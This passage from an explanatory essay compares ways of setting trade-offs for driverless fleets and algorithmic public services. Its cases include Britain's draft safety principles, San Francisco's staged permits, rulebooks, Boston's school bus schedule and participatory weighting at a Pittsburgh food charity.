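The department's most important reason is that a higher bar would delay cars that could prevent injuries. Whether this justifies a lower bar depends on the length of the delay and the size of the improvement. Suppose cars at the lower standard would prevent 100 injuries a year, and cars at a higher one would prevent 120 but arrive two years later. 200 injuries that could have been prevented would happen during the delay, and the safer cars would need ten years on the road to make up for them. If the delay were three months, they would need 15 months.

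This argument is not an objection to starting at the lower standard and raising it on a published schedule. The Act makes raising the standard fairly easy, since a revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

Critics think the human benchmark is too low. The Department for Transport's summary of 80 responses to its earlier call for evidence includes the argument that people expect far more of driverless cars than of human drivers, as they do of trains and aircraft. CIHT wants a measurable cut in deaths and serious injuries, which goes beyond matching careful drivers. But one respondent to the call for evidence warned that very cautious cars could provoke other motorists into driving aggressively.

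The consultation closed in September 2026. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, an intelligent transport industry body, supports the draft as a sensible foundation. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association techUK also backs the standard and its lack of numerical targets, but wants more guidance and asks officials to apply the principles flexibly. techUK's members include companies that would have to meet the standard, so its support is not independent evidence that the standard is strict enough.

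In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) questioned whether operators' safety results from American cities would hold on London's more complex roads. The draft already partly addresses this doubt by requiring comparisons with human drivers to use data from comparable places.

The department is now analysing the responses. Simon Lightwood, the minister who launched the consultation, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final statement would come before it in 2027. Meanwhile, the robotaxis that began carrying passengers in London on 3 September have safety drivers at the wheel, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

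### San Francisco's staged permits

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) sets out the kind of numerical limits that the British government turned down. It is only a proposal, and California's state regulators, not the city, issue the permits.

An operator would pass through five stages: testing with a safety driver, a driverless pilot without fares, and three stages of paid service. In the pilot, cars would drive at no more than 25 miles an hour, in the evening, in fair weather and mainly in quieter districts. The operator could run up to 50 cars for every 250,000 residents. By the last stage that cap would rise to 1,000, and most other restrictions would be gone.

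To advance to the next stage, the operator would have to stay within limits on harm and disruption per 100 million miles. The provisional limits, taken from national figures for human drivers, are 132 crashes that damage only property, 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths. The limit on incidents that obstruct emergency crews would tighten as the fleet grew, from 7,000 in the pilot to 200 in the last stage.

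SFCTA tested the scheme on an invented company, Omicron, which had one minor crash in its first 309,000 driverless miles. That is 324 crashes per 100 million miles, well over the limit, so Omicron went on provisional status until further driving brought the rate down. Any operator with a crash of this type would exceed the limit until it had driven about 760,000 miles.

A dangerous fleet can also look safe if it has driven too few miles. An operator could enter the last stage after 5 million driverless miles. A fleet that killed people at ten times the permitted rate would have about an even chance of driving that far without a death.

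The department in London was therefore right that early crash rates prove little. But SFCTA's expert panel designed its scheme mainly to manage the risk while nobody knows whether the cars are safe, rather than to prove that they are. Caps on fleet size limit how many people a bad system can hurt before the evidence comes in. After an incident, regulators could demote an operator, revoke its permit or take no action, depending on how serious the incident was and who caused it. They would have to give their reasons. Britain could combine the two approaches by testing behaviour before authorisation and adding numerical limits as fleets grow.

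### What a floor costs

Choosing the best policy that meets a floor is a form of constrained optimisation. With *E*(*a*) for the efficiency of policy *a*, *S*(*a*) for its safety and *f* for the floor, the city solves

maximise *E*(*a*) subject to *S*(*a*) ≥ *f*.

With only four policies, the cost of raising the floor comes in jumps. Going from 51 to 71 costs nothing, and the next point costs 19 points of efficiency. With a continuous choice, such as a setting for how gently the cars drive, the cost changes smoothly. Suppose that in one district the setting trades the two goods along the curve

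*E* = 90 − (*S* − 50)²/40, for *S* between 50 and 95.

With a safety floor of 70, the most efficient setting that the city allows scores exactly 70 for safety and 80 for efficiency. Raising the floor to 71 lowers efficiency to about 79. Mathematicians call the efficiency lost per extra point of required safety the constraint's multiplier, λ. On this curve, λ = (*f* − 50)/20 at a floor of *f*, so λ is 1 when the floor is 70 and 2 when it is 90. If the city would have chosen a safer setting anyway, the floor has no effect and λ is zero.

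The multiplier λ links floors to weighted sums. A city that set no floor and maximised *E* + λ*S* with λ = 1 would choose the same setting as a city with a floor of 70. An economist can therefore object that the floor is just an unstated weight.

Raising the same safety floor by a point can also reduce efficiency more in one district than in another. Suppose gentle driving holds up more traffic in a second district, where *E* = 90 − (*S* − 50)²/20. Raising the floor there from 70 to 71 would reduce efficiency by about 2 points. If the city lowered the floor by one point in that district and raised it by one point in the first, total safety would stay the same and total efficiency would rise by about a point. Keeping the floors equal therefore wastes efficiency, as in the earlier example of the left-turn ban and the storm rule.

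The city can answer part of this objection by publishing the implied price whenever it sets a floor. It may still keep the floor equal, since residents of the second district could reasonably say they are owed the same protection as everyone else, even if protecting them costs more.

### Ranking the rules

Giving safety strict priority goes further than setting a minimum standard, because the city then compares policies on safety alone and uses the other criteria only to break ties. Caution-first wins with a safety score of 95, and would still win against a policy that scored 94 on safety and 100 on everything else.

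Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving used a priority of this kind in its 2017 rules, which put protecting people before protecting property. The commission also forbade offsetting victims against one another, so programmers may not have a car sacrifice one person to save others. That ban restricts the reasons for which someone may choose an outcome, regardless of the total number of victims, so it is neither a minimum standard nor a very large weight. The commission accepted general programming that lowers the number of injuries, which leaves room for fleet policies that reduce risk before anyone knows who would be hurt.

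In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, turned priorities into instructions that software can follow. Each rule in a rulebook scores every possible course of events by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above 45 kilometres an hour. A rule against hitting people might measure the energy a crash transfers to their bodies, so that a car unable to avoid a collision would still slow down as much as it could.

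The rulebook then ranks the rules. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less badly. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane, a car may cross a double line to miss an obstacle. When the rules form a single ranked list, each rule has strict priority over those below it.

The list can also leave some rules unranked against each other. In one example, an obstacle blocks the lane, and the car can stop, squeeze past or cross the lane marking. The rule against getting stuck ranks highest, so squeezing past and crossing are both better than stopping. But if nobody has ranked keeping clear of obstacles against keeping in lane, the rulebook doesn't settle which of the two to choose. Censi and colleagues think that, ideally, national regulation based on public discussion would set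 the main priorities and developers would fill in the rest.

A rulebook always leaves at least one option, whereas a floor can rule out all of them. In the example, a safety floor of 96 would rule out every policy, and the city could decide not to run a fleet. But a car already on the road has to do something, even when every option is bad.

The order of the rules can favour particular interests, however. Another example puts avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding collisions that others cause. The car therefore hits an obstacle in its lane rather than swerve into oncoming traffic, which seems sensible. Applied strictly, though, the same ranking might put the operator's legal interests above the safety of the people in the crash, because the car would allow a severe crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a slight one that was its own.

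Later work has tried to make rulebooks easier to adjust. *ScenicRules* (2026) puts rules into groups and ranks the groups, so users have fewer priorities to set. An algorithm then swaps priorities between groups to match people's judgements of sample drives as closely as possible. Learning such preferences accurately remains difficult.

### Whether floors and rankings hide weights

A floor of 70 selects Balanced from the four policies, and no set of weights can do the same. This shows that not every floor or ranking is equivalent to a weighted sum. If they all were, a city would do better to state the weights.

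To follow a ranking of priorities exactly, a vehicle's planner must solve one optimisation problem for each level and another for overall performance, perhaps 100 times a second. Many planners therefore use a single weighted sum instead, with much larger weights on the higher levels. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues worked out when this shortcut gives the same answer as the ranking.

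The proofs cover convex problems, in which a blend of two permitted options is also permitted. If the penalty grows in proportion to the violation, finite weights can reproduce the ranking, and how large they must be depends on the multipliers. If the penalty grows with the square of the violation, no finite weight can reproduce the ranking when the relevant multiplier is above zero. A tiny violation then adds almost no penalty, so the planner always chooses a plan with a small violation. Multiplying the weight by ten still leaves about a tenth of that violation.

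They also tested weights for safety, law and comfort in simulated driving. The customary ratio was 100 to 10 to 1, but weights calibrated on driving records were nearly equal in nine of eleven types of situation. Where the data constrained the comfort weight, it had to be at least about 89, compared with 10 in the customary setting. No single set of weights stayed valid throughout a simulated drive, and a valid set was typically no longer valid the next time the researchers checked.

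At a given moment, a ranking of rules may well behave like a set of weights, but those weights change with the traffic. Someone who wants consistent weights will see that as a flaw. A defender of rankings can reply that the order of the rules ought to stay constant, and that the weights are only a by-product.

Setting minimum standards still involves weighing goals against each other in two places. Censi and colleagues allow developers to combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and somebody has to decide how high each minimum standard should be. The British government chose its standard by balancing road safety against the benefits of getting the cars into use, though nobody put a number on that trade-off. But ministers make the trade-off once, in a document that Parliament has to approve, and an operator cannot reopen it whenever a shorter route would save money.

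### Whether strict priority would keep every car parked

One objection to always putting safety first is that the city would have to park every car, because parked cars hit nobody. Even Caution-first would be too risky by that standard.

One reply is that the city has to consider how people would travel without the fleet. If would-be riders drive themselves home tired or drunk, parking the fleet could cause more injuries than running it. Britain's aim of making roads safer than they would otherwise be includes this comparison. The reply works only if the fleet is safer than the journeys it replaces, which is doubtful when its riders would otherwise take a train. It also gives the city no reason to let the cars go faster than the safest possible speed, however long the trips become.

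Rulebooks offer a better solution. Once a car fully complies with a safety rule, its violation score is zero, and extra caution cannot improve it. Many possible drives then tie at zero, and the car chooses between them using lower-ranked rules, such as taking the shortest path. This approach avoids keeping every car parked because each safety rule sets a minimum standard and takes strict priority only when a car falls below it.

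A city could instead treat small differences in safety as ties, but its preferences can then form a cycle, so that whichever policy it chooses, it prefers another. Suppose differences of up to 5 points count as ties and efficiency breaks them. Policy P scores 78 on safety and 40 on efficiency, Q scores 74 and 50, and R scores 70 and 60. Q beats P and R beats Q on efficiency, but P beats R on safety because they are 8 points apart.

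The city can avoid this circle by measuring the tolerance from the safest available policy. The best safety score is 78, so the city keeps every policy that scores at least 73 and chooses Q, the more efficient of the two that remain. Among the original four policies, only Caution-first would remain unless the tolerance were at least 24 points.

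## Showing officials the options and letting them choose

If a city fixes weights, floors or priorities in advance, it commits itself before it knows which policy they will select. It can instead ask analysts to compute the Pareto-efficient policies, meaning those where no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. The analysts show these policies to officials, who choose one and are accountable for the choice.

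The case for this approach is that people find it easier to judge an outcome than a formula. An official with no view on whether efficiency deserves a weight of 0.38 or 0.39 may have a firm view on losing 60 points of fairness, which is what that small step did in the earlier example. Officials can also agree on a policy without agreeing on their reasons. They may choose Balanced, which no weights can select. And they can see what each option costs. If officials start from Coverage-first, the alternatives look like this:

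| Switch from Coverage-first to | Efficiency | Safety | Fairness | Autonomy | Long-term well-being |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed-first | +40 | −20 | −60 | +20 | −40 |
| Caution-first | −10 | +25 | −40 | −10 | −10 |
| Balanced | +9 | +1 | −35 | +3 | −18 |

An official who prefers Caution-first has to explain to the worst-served district why 25 points of safety are worth 40 points of its service, and cannot attribute the choice to a formula.

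### How Boston planned its school buses

Boston's public schools tried something similar with human-driven buses. Busing took up more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget, and staff planned the routes by hand. Each bus served several schools in a morning, so the 125 public schools started at different times, mostly around 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. Changing one school's start time could disrupt the bus routes of several others.

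A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a competition to plan the routes by computer. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Assign students to stops within walking distance of home, using as few stops as possible.
2. Link each school's stops into trips, and produce several versions, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides.
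3. Choose one version for every school so that buses can go on to serve other schools.
4. Write the day's schedule for each bus.

The third step matters because the best routes for one school may be bad for the district as a whole. In the team's tests, computing two versions of each school's routes and choosing among them for all schools together improved results by 20 percent over taking the best version for each school separately.

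The algorithm found routes that needed 530 buses, while the manual plan used 650. To make the change smoother, officials took only 50 buses off the road in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

Louisville's school district went further. It hired a company to redraw its bus routes by algorithm and cut them from 730 to 600, about the same proportion as the full cut available in Boston. *AI bus route fail* (2023) cites reports that the result was a "transportation disaster" and argues that what a planner decides to optimise usually matters more than how. The two cities differed in other ways, but Boston's officials had a reason not to make the full cut.

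Choosing start times was harder because the number of possible combinations is enormous. The team gave each pair of schools a score for how easily one bus could serve both at given start times. The program then picked a few schools at random, found their best times while holding the others fixed, and repeated this until the schedule stopped improving.

The team added other goals to bus costs in a weighted sum and varied the weights to explore tens of thousands of trade-offs. Officials did not have to settle on weights first, but the analysts still used weights to generate the options. Weighted sums can miss compromises like Balanced. Analysts can find these by optimising one goal while varying the minimum levels required for the others.

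### What the city chose and who stood to lose

Under the existing schedule, 74 percent of high-school students started before 8 a.m., which doctors consider too early for teenagers, and 33 percent of elementary pupils finished after 4 p.m. The cheapest new schedules could cut the fleet to 450 buses. Schedules that gave families the start times they preferred, mostly between 8:00 and 8:30, were far more expensive. Each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars.

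The computation also showed that the district could reduce both early high-school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost. Eger, a district official, told Route Fifty (2019) that seeing the cost and equity effects of a policy change was "really eye opening".

After a consultation, the district settled on four main aims, which it wanted to pursue equitably: later high-school starts, earlier elementary finishes, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and savings to spend in classrooms. On 6 December 2017 the school committee unanimously approved a policy built on these aims. The district chose the scenario that Bertsimas and colleagues label "Optimal". It would have left 6 percent of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. and 15 percent of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m., and saved up to $18 million.

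The plan also spread the popular start times more evenly. Under the old schedules, 39 percent of white students started between 8 and 9, and the share was smaller in other groups. Under the new one, about 54 percent of each major racial and ethnic group would have started then, law professor Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019).

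But 84 percent of schools would have had new times, and 17 of them would have opened at least two hours earlier. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes some of the families affected. One elementary school's day would have ended at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10, so working parents would have had to find and pay for hours of extra care. The Henderson School, which teaches medically fragile children alongside others, would have opened at 7:15 instead of 8:30, although the district had promised exceptions for such schools. One three-year-old there, who was fed through a tube overnight, already needed almost two hours to get ready.

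Equal start times could also impose unequal burdens. The local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, objected that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). A fairness measure that included start times but not families' ability to adjust to them would have left out this difference.

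Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan. On 22 December, 16 days after the vote, superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he conceded that the new times would disrupt families more than the district had intended.

The district kept the new bus routes, which saved money without lengthening the average ride, so most families had little reason to object. The start times took convenient hours from some families and gave them to others, and disrupted the routines of many more.

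### Why the plan failed

Officials had compared many scenarios, but families saw one finished schedule. The consultation reached about 10,000 people, but Goodman writes that it did not make clear how the schedule would change for students or let families try the model themselves.

Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab had helped write an opinion article criticising the city's process, but reconsidered after meeting the algorithm's designers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he argues that people who understood the plan's aims would have agreed that it was better on the whole. That is a guess, and Goodman accepts that too many families might have rejected the change however well the district explained it. Showing people the trade-offs can even make agreement harder. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) suggests that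 the algorithm added to the conflict by making the choices stark.

A simpler explanation is that the four aims left out stability. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school's start time move by more than an hour from one year to the next. The analysts could have added that limit and shown officials how much it set back the other aims. Goodman expects that more stability would have meant less equity, but nobody had shown the public that trade-off before the vote.

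Two members of the Boston team changed their approach in San Francisco. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) describes a system that let officials explore schedules themselves. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue works, the team used a rougher estimate of bus costs to produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. It narrowed the schedules to a few thousand good ones and built a spreadsheet in which officials ticked the constraints they wanted and saw the best remaining options.

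San Francisco changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved in a later survey of nearly 28,000 elementary-school families and staff. The spreadsheet may not fully explain these results. A new state law required later starts for older pupils, and the district planned the change while its schools were teaching online, when families' routines had already broken down.

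### Multi-criteria decision analysis

Boston's omission shows why a city needs an orderly way to decide what to include in the comparison. Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for this. A group agrees on the options and the criteria, then scores each option on each criterion. Usually it also adds up each option's weighted scores and checks whether different weights would change the ranking. The group can treat the totals as a recommendation, or stop at the table of scores and debate the options directly.

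Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to driverless cars. They compared four options: today's traffic without driverless cars, driverless cars without regulation, regulated driverless cars that individuals could own, and regulated driverless cars that only commercial fleets could own. Their criteria were 13 harms, including deaths, job losses and the marginalisation of communities, and eight benefits, including environmental protection and accountability.

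Nineteen researchers, mainly engineers, philosophers and political scientists, met for a workshop in February 2020. They scored the harms and benefits of the options, first on a four-point scale and then on a ten-point one, and rated how much each criterion mattered. The organisers used the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's results from one round before answering the next.

Regulated commercial fleets came out best, with the most benefits and the least harm. They ranked slightly above regulated private cars and clearly above unregulated ones. Most participants gave the criteria similar weights. Splitting the question into 21 parts also showed that participants thought unregulated cars might do as much for economic activity as regulated commercial fleets, or more.

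The ranking is less reliable than the agreement suggests. Participants had seen one another's earlier results, so some may have moved towards the group. The study set the benefits of today's traffic at a baseline of zero instead of having participants score them, so that option could not do well on benefits. The criteria also overlap. The study uses traffic jams to illustrate both a harm (lost time) and a benefit (protecting the environment), so a policy that reduced jams could be credited twice.

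Dubljevic and colleagues recommend that legislators consider the results, though they acknowledge that such a panel is far from representative of society. For a city, the questionnaire may be more useful than the ranking. "Regulated fleet" covers all four policies in the running example, so officials would have to score each one separately. But because the questionnaire includes harm to communities and loss of social contact, officials who use it are less likely to overlook an effect the way Boston overlooked stability.

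### Too many options to inspect

Officials can study four policies in an afternoon, but a real fleet has many adjustable settings, and five criteria eliminate few of the combinations. Each added criterion makes it more likely that a policy will outscore any given alternative on at least one. If 1,000 policies had scores that were unrelated across criteria, an average of seven or eight would be Pareto-efficient on two criteria and about 157 on five. The number is higher when the criteria conflict.

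Somebody therefore has to draw up a shortlist, and that person can influence which policy officials choose. Suppose an analyst shows the city only Speed-first, Balanced and Caution-first. Balanced looks like a sensible compromise, and officials never learn that another policy would raise fairness by 35 points while lowering efficiency by 9. The analyst may steer them this way without intending to. Even calling one scenario "optimal" hides the judgement about what to optimise.

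The operator of a driverless fleet may be the only party with enough data to compute the options. Waymo's public filing in California, for example, omits local trip counts. A city could require operators to disclose their data as a condition of operating, publish the full set of options, and let residents or rival analysts submit their own. After Boston dropped its plan, the Globe published a simulation that let readers adjust the priorities. Ito thinks the simulation would have been extremely useful from the start.

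Interactive methods narrow down a large set of policies by asking officials questions. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining policies, eight questions would reduce 157 policies to one. In the four-policy example, an official might first say that fairness must not fall below 50, which removes Speed-first, and then that efficiency must reach 45, which removes Caution-first. The official would then choose between Balanced and Coverage-first by deciding whether Balanced's gains are worth its losses on fairness and long-term well-being.

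However, answering too early can rule out an option before the official has considered every goal. If the official had begun by asking for an efficiency of at least 55, Coverage-first would have been ruled out before fairness came up. A good tool shows which options each answer removes and lets the official undo the answer. This makes the floors provisional, unlike those a city sets before seeing any options.

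Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested whether AI systems could do the questioning. They used a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times for each, which gives 59,049 possible schedules. One language model played a parent, principal or official with fixed preferences and described them in everyday language. Another model tried to work out those preferences and used optimisation software to propose schedules.

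Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the simulated decision-makers got their best possible schedule 65 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent after a single exchange. Results after a single exchange were poor even when the decision-maker tried to explain everything at the start. Assistants with instructions and tools made for the task found better schedules in fewer exchanges than a general chatbot, though newer models narrowed the gap.

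The experiment suggests that asking repeatedly works better than asking once. It is weaker evidence about real officials, who may lack settled preferences and may change their minds because of how an assistant frames a question. Each conversation also involved only one decision-maker, whereas Boston's difficulty was that thousands of people wanted different things.

### Whether officials speak for those who lose

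Even an official who understands every option may not be affected by its drawbacks. In Boston, schools with more disadvantaged pupils responded to the survey on start times at lower rates. According to Ito, nearly everyone in a photograph of the protesters was white, though white families made up about 15 percent of the school system. The NAACP opposed the plan too, so the dispute was not simply between privileged parents and everyone else. But the families who would have gained were less visible. When Chang withdrew the plan, the teachers' union pointed out that this was bad news for many families who had welcomed later high-school starts, and for schools whose day ended after 4 p.m.

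One argument for leaving the choice to officials is that they can respond to protest. Chang dropped the plan within weeks, while a fixed formula would have kept producing the same schedule. Yet this kind of accountability favours people who notice a loss quickly and have time to organise. Losses from a driverless fleet may be harder to notice than a new school timetable. If cars gradually spend less time in an outlying district, residents may see only longer waits, with no announcement to protest against.

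Goodman proposes giving families a tool for challenging results, which would show how changing the outcome for one person or neighbourhood affects everyone else. For a fleet, residents of a poorly served district could ask what riders elsewhere would lose if the district's service rose by ten points, and officials would have to answer. The district would get a hearing, but officials would still decide how much weight to give its loss.

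## Letting the people affected set the weights

A city can give a poorly served district a hearing, but it can also let everyone the fleet affects, including riders, pedestrians and the district's residents, set the trade-off themselves.

People affected by a fleet policy know about costs that planners miss, as parents did in Boston. They also have a moral claim to help shape the policy, even if an expert would choose just as well, because it decides who waits, who faces more danger and whose street fills with traffic. Gilman adds in *Democratizing AI* that people trust decisions more when they understand and can influence how they are made, though badly designed participation can backfire.

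*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) argues that asking people about their general values isn't enough. People who share a principle still disagree about the measures, thresholds and trade-offs that software needs, and if nobody asks about those, the designers choose them. Lee and colleagues therefore had a charity's supporters and users build the rule themselves.

### How a food charity built its dispatch rule

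412 Food Rescue, in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and caterers, assigns each donation to an organisation such as a food pantry, and finds a volunteer to drive it there. Like a driverless fleet, it has to balance efficiency against fairness. Sending food to the nearest recipient keeps drives short but tends to favour recipients with less need, because donors are often in wealthier areas. Staff assigned donations by hand, each sometimes handling more than 100 a day, and a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations.

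Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting one couple as a single volunteer. In the first session, participants used a website to compare pairs of invented recipients and choose which of each pair should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, number of clients, time since their last delivery and a few other factors. Each participant made 40 to 50 of these choices in an hour, and 13 of them later made 50 to 100 more.

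From these answers, software estimated how much each factor mattered to each person. It gave a recipient *x* the score

*u*(*x*) = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ describe the recipient and *β*₁ to *β*ₙ are that person's weights. People don't always answer consistently, so the method adds random noise to the scores. With the noise suitably scaled, the chance that someone picks A over B is Φ(*u*(A) − *u*(B)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point gives 84 percent. The software looks for the weights that best fit the person's actual choices.

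The result is a weighted sum, but each person has their own weights, and nobody has to say how many minutes of driving a point of poverty is worth. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten preferred the model the software had learned and five preferred their own rule. On 50 new pairs, the learned models predicted an average of 83 percent of people's choices, compared with 78 percent for the handwritten rules. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56 to 94 percent.

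Sometimes the two methods got different values from the same person. One staff member gave travel time a high weight in the comparisons, which made her think of daily operations, but favoured poorer neighbourhoods when she wrote a rule. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. Another participant kept his handwritten rule, although it predicted his choices less well, because he thought policy should follow from principles. If a city asks residents for their weights, the way it asks will partly determine their answers.

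To combine the models, Lee and colleagues used the Borda count. Each model ranks all *m* options, the option in place *k* gets *m* − *k* points, and the option with the most points wins. Besides setting the weights on travel time and poverty, the participants had to decide how much weight to give one another. All but one thought that people's influence should depend on their role. *WeBuildAI* reports that, on average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the six donors about two.

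### What the new rule changed

Lee and colleagues applied the rule to 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018 and compared the results with what staff had done.

| | Staff's choices | Participants' rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
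| Median local poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median local household income | $42,255 | $40,275 |

The Gini index, which is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, fell from 68 to 42. Choosing recipients at random would have given 32.

The rule sent food to poorer areas and shortened the drives, so the old choices had been wasteful as well as uneven. Staff had tended to pick recipients they had recently dealt with. But the comparison doesn't show that participation caused the improvement, because Lee and colleagues did not test a rule written by engineers or managers alone, which might have improved on the overworked dispatchers' choices just as much. The test was also a simulation, so no volunteer had to agree to a trip.

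There is better evidence that participation gave the charity new information. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One staff member suspected she had mostly heard from people who complained. Participants generally came to trust the charity more, though one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food.

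The software took about five seconds to rank recipients for a donation, and Lee and colleagues thought the method was unsuitable for decisions that must be made in under a second. So participants in a driverless fleet would probably do better to vote on its policies than on each trip.

### Five groups vote on the fleet

Suppose five groups of residents vote on the city's four policies. Each group cares about one criterion and ranks the policies by their scores on it.

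| Group | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Speed-first | Balanced | Coverage-first | Caution-first |
| Safety | Caution-first | Balanced | Coverage-first | Speed-first |
| Fairness | Coverage-first | Balanced | Caution-first | Speed-first |
| Autonomy | Speed-first | Balanced | Coverage-first | Caution-first |
| Long-term well-being | Coverage-first | Caution-first | Balanced | Speed-first |

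If the city counts only first choices, Speed-first and Coverage-first tie with two votes each, Caution-first gets one and Balanced gets none. Coverage-first then wins a run-off between the leaders 3 to 2. But when the groups compare the policies two at a time, Balanced beats every other policy 3 to 2. Under the Borda count, Balanced and Coverage-first tie with 9 points each, and the other two get 6 each.

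A majority vote can select Balanced, even though no set of weights could. The result also depends on whether the groups vote on policies or on weights. If each group honestly put all its weight on its own criterion and the city averaged the answers, the criteria would get equal weights, and the same people would have chosen Coverage-first instead.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids every difficulty of this kind. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, and set three conditions:

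- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem says that no rule can meet all three.

The Borda count breaks the second condition. Suppose someone puts the engineer's fifth policy back on the ballot. No group would choose it, because Coverage-first beats it in every column, but the fairness and long-term groups rank it between Coverage-first and Balanced. That widens Coverage-first's lead over Balanced in those groups' scores, and Coverage-first wins by 14 points to 12. If the city instead removes Caution-first from the original ballot, Balanced wins by 6 to 5. Whoever draws up the ballot can therefore decide the result, much like an analyst who draws up a shortlist.

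Comparing policies two at a time meets the second condition, but the results can form a cycle. Suppose only the efficiency, safety and fairness groups vote, Balanced isn't an option, and Coverage-first scores 45 on safety instead of 70. Speed-first then beats Coverage-first, Coverage-first beats Caution-first, and Caution-first beats Speed-first, each by 2 to 1.

Majority voting can still give a clear order, as it does among the original four policies: Balanced, Coverage-first, Caution-first, Speed-first. Circles also can't arise when an odd number of people vote on one setting, such as how gently the cars drive, and everyone prefers settings closer to their own favourite. The median voter's favourite then wins. With five criteria, the options can rarely be placed along a single scale like this.

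Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, and rankings leave out how much people care. The three groups that prefer Balanced to Coverage-first gain 9, 3 and 1 points under Balanced, while the other two lose 35 and 18. Adding up the points would favour Coverage-first, but this assumes that a point matters equally to every group. A weighted sum with equal weights makes the same assumption, so the city would still have to defend its weights.

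### False answers and missing voters

Groups can also gain by voting dishonestly. In the Borda tie, the long-term group could make Coverage-first win 9 to 8 by ranking Balanced last. If the efficiency group responded by ranking Coverage-first last, the two policies would tie again at 8.

Lee and colleagues consider such tactics almost impossible in their system, because one person's model affects many future decisions that nobody can predict. This argument is less convincing for factors that stay the same, since a large food pantry would benefit repeatedly from a model that favoured large recipients. It is weaker still for a city that holds one vote on four known policies.

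Another weakness is the small sample. Eight of the 23 participants dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed, and all but one were white. A larger group usually means less information from each person. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes an earlier version of the method, which had only about 14 comparisons per voter from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. A few careful participants can point out a drawback that nobody had considered, but they can't show how many others share their view.

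The people who ate the food didn't take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked. Staff from the recipient organisations represented their interests instead.

In the fleet example, one missing group changes the result. If the fairness group represents the worst-served district and its residents don't vote, Speed-first wins on first choices with two votes, against one each for Coverage-first and Caution-first. Those residents would get the policy that serves them worst. A city could reserve places for them, hold meetings nearby and pay people for their time, as Lee and colleagues did at $10 an hour. The city would still have to decide how many votes each group deserves.

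### Britain's workshops on driverless safety

The British government gave the public a more limited role. While preparing its safety principles for driverless cars, it commissioned six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and a rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each place. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes how participants watched a video, questioned an expert, discussed road incidents and considered what evidence would persuade them that a car was safe. They completed surveys before and after the workshops.

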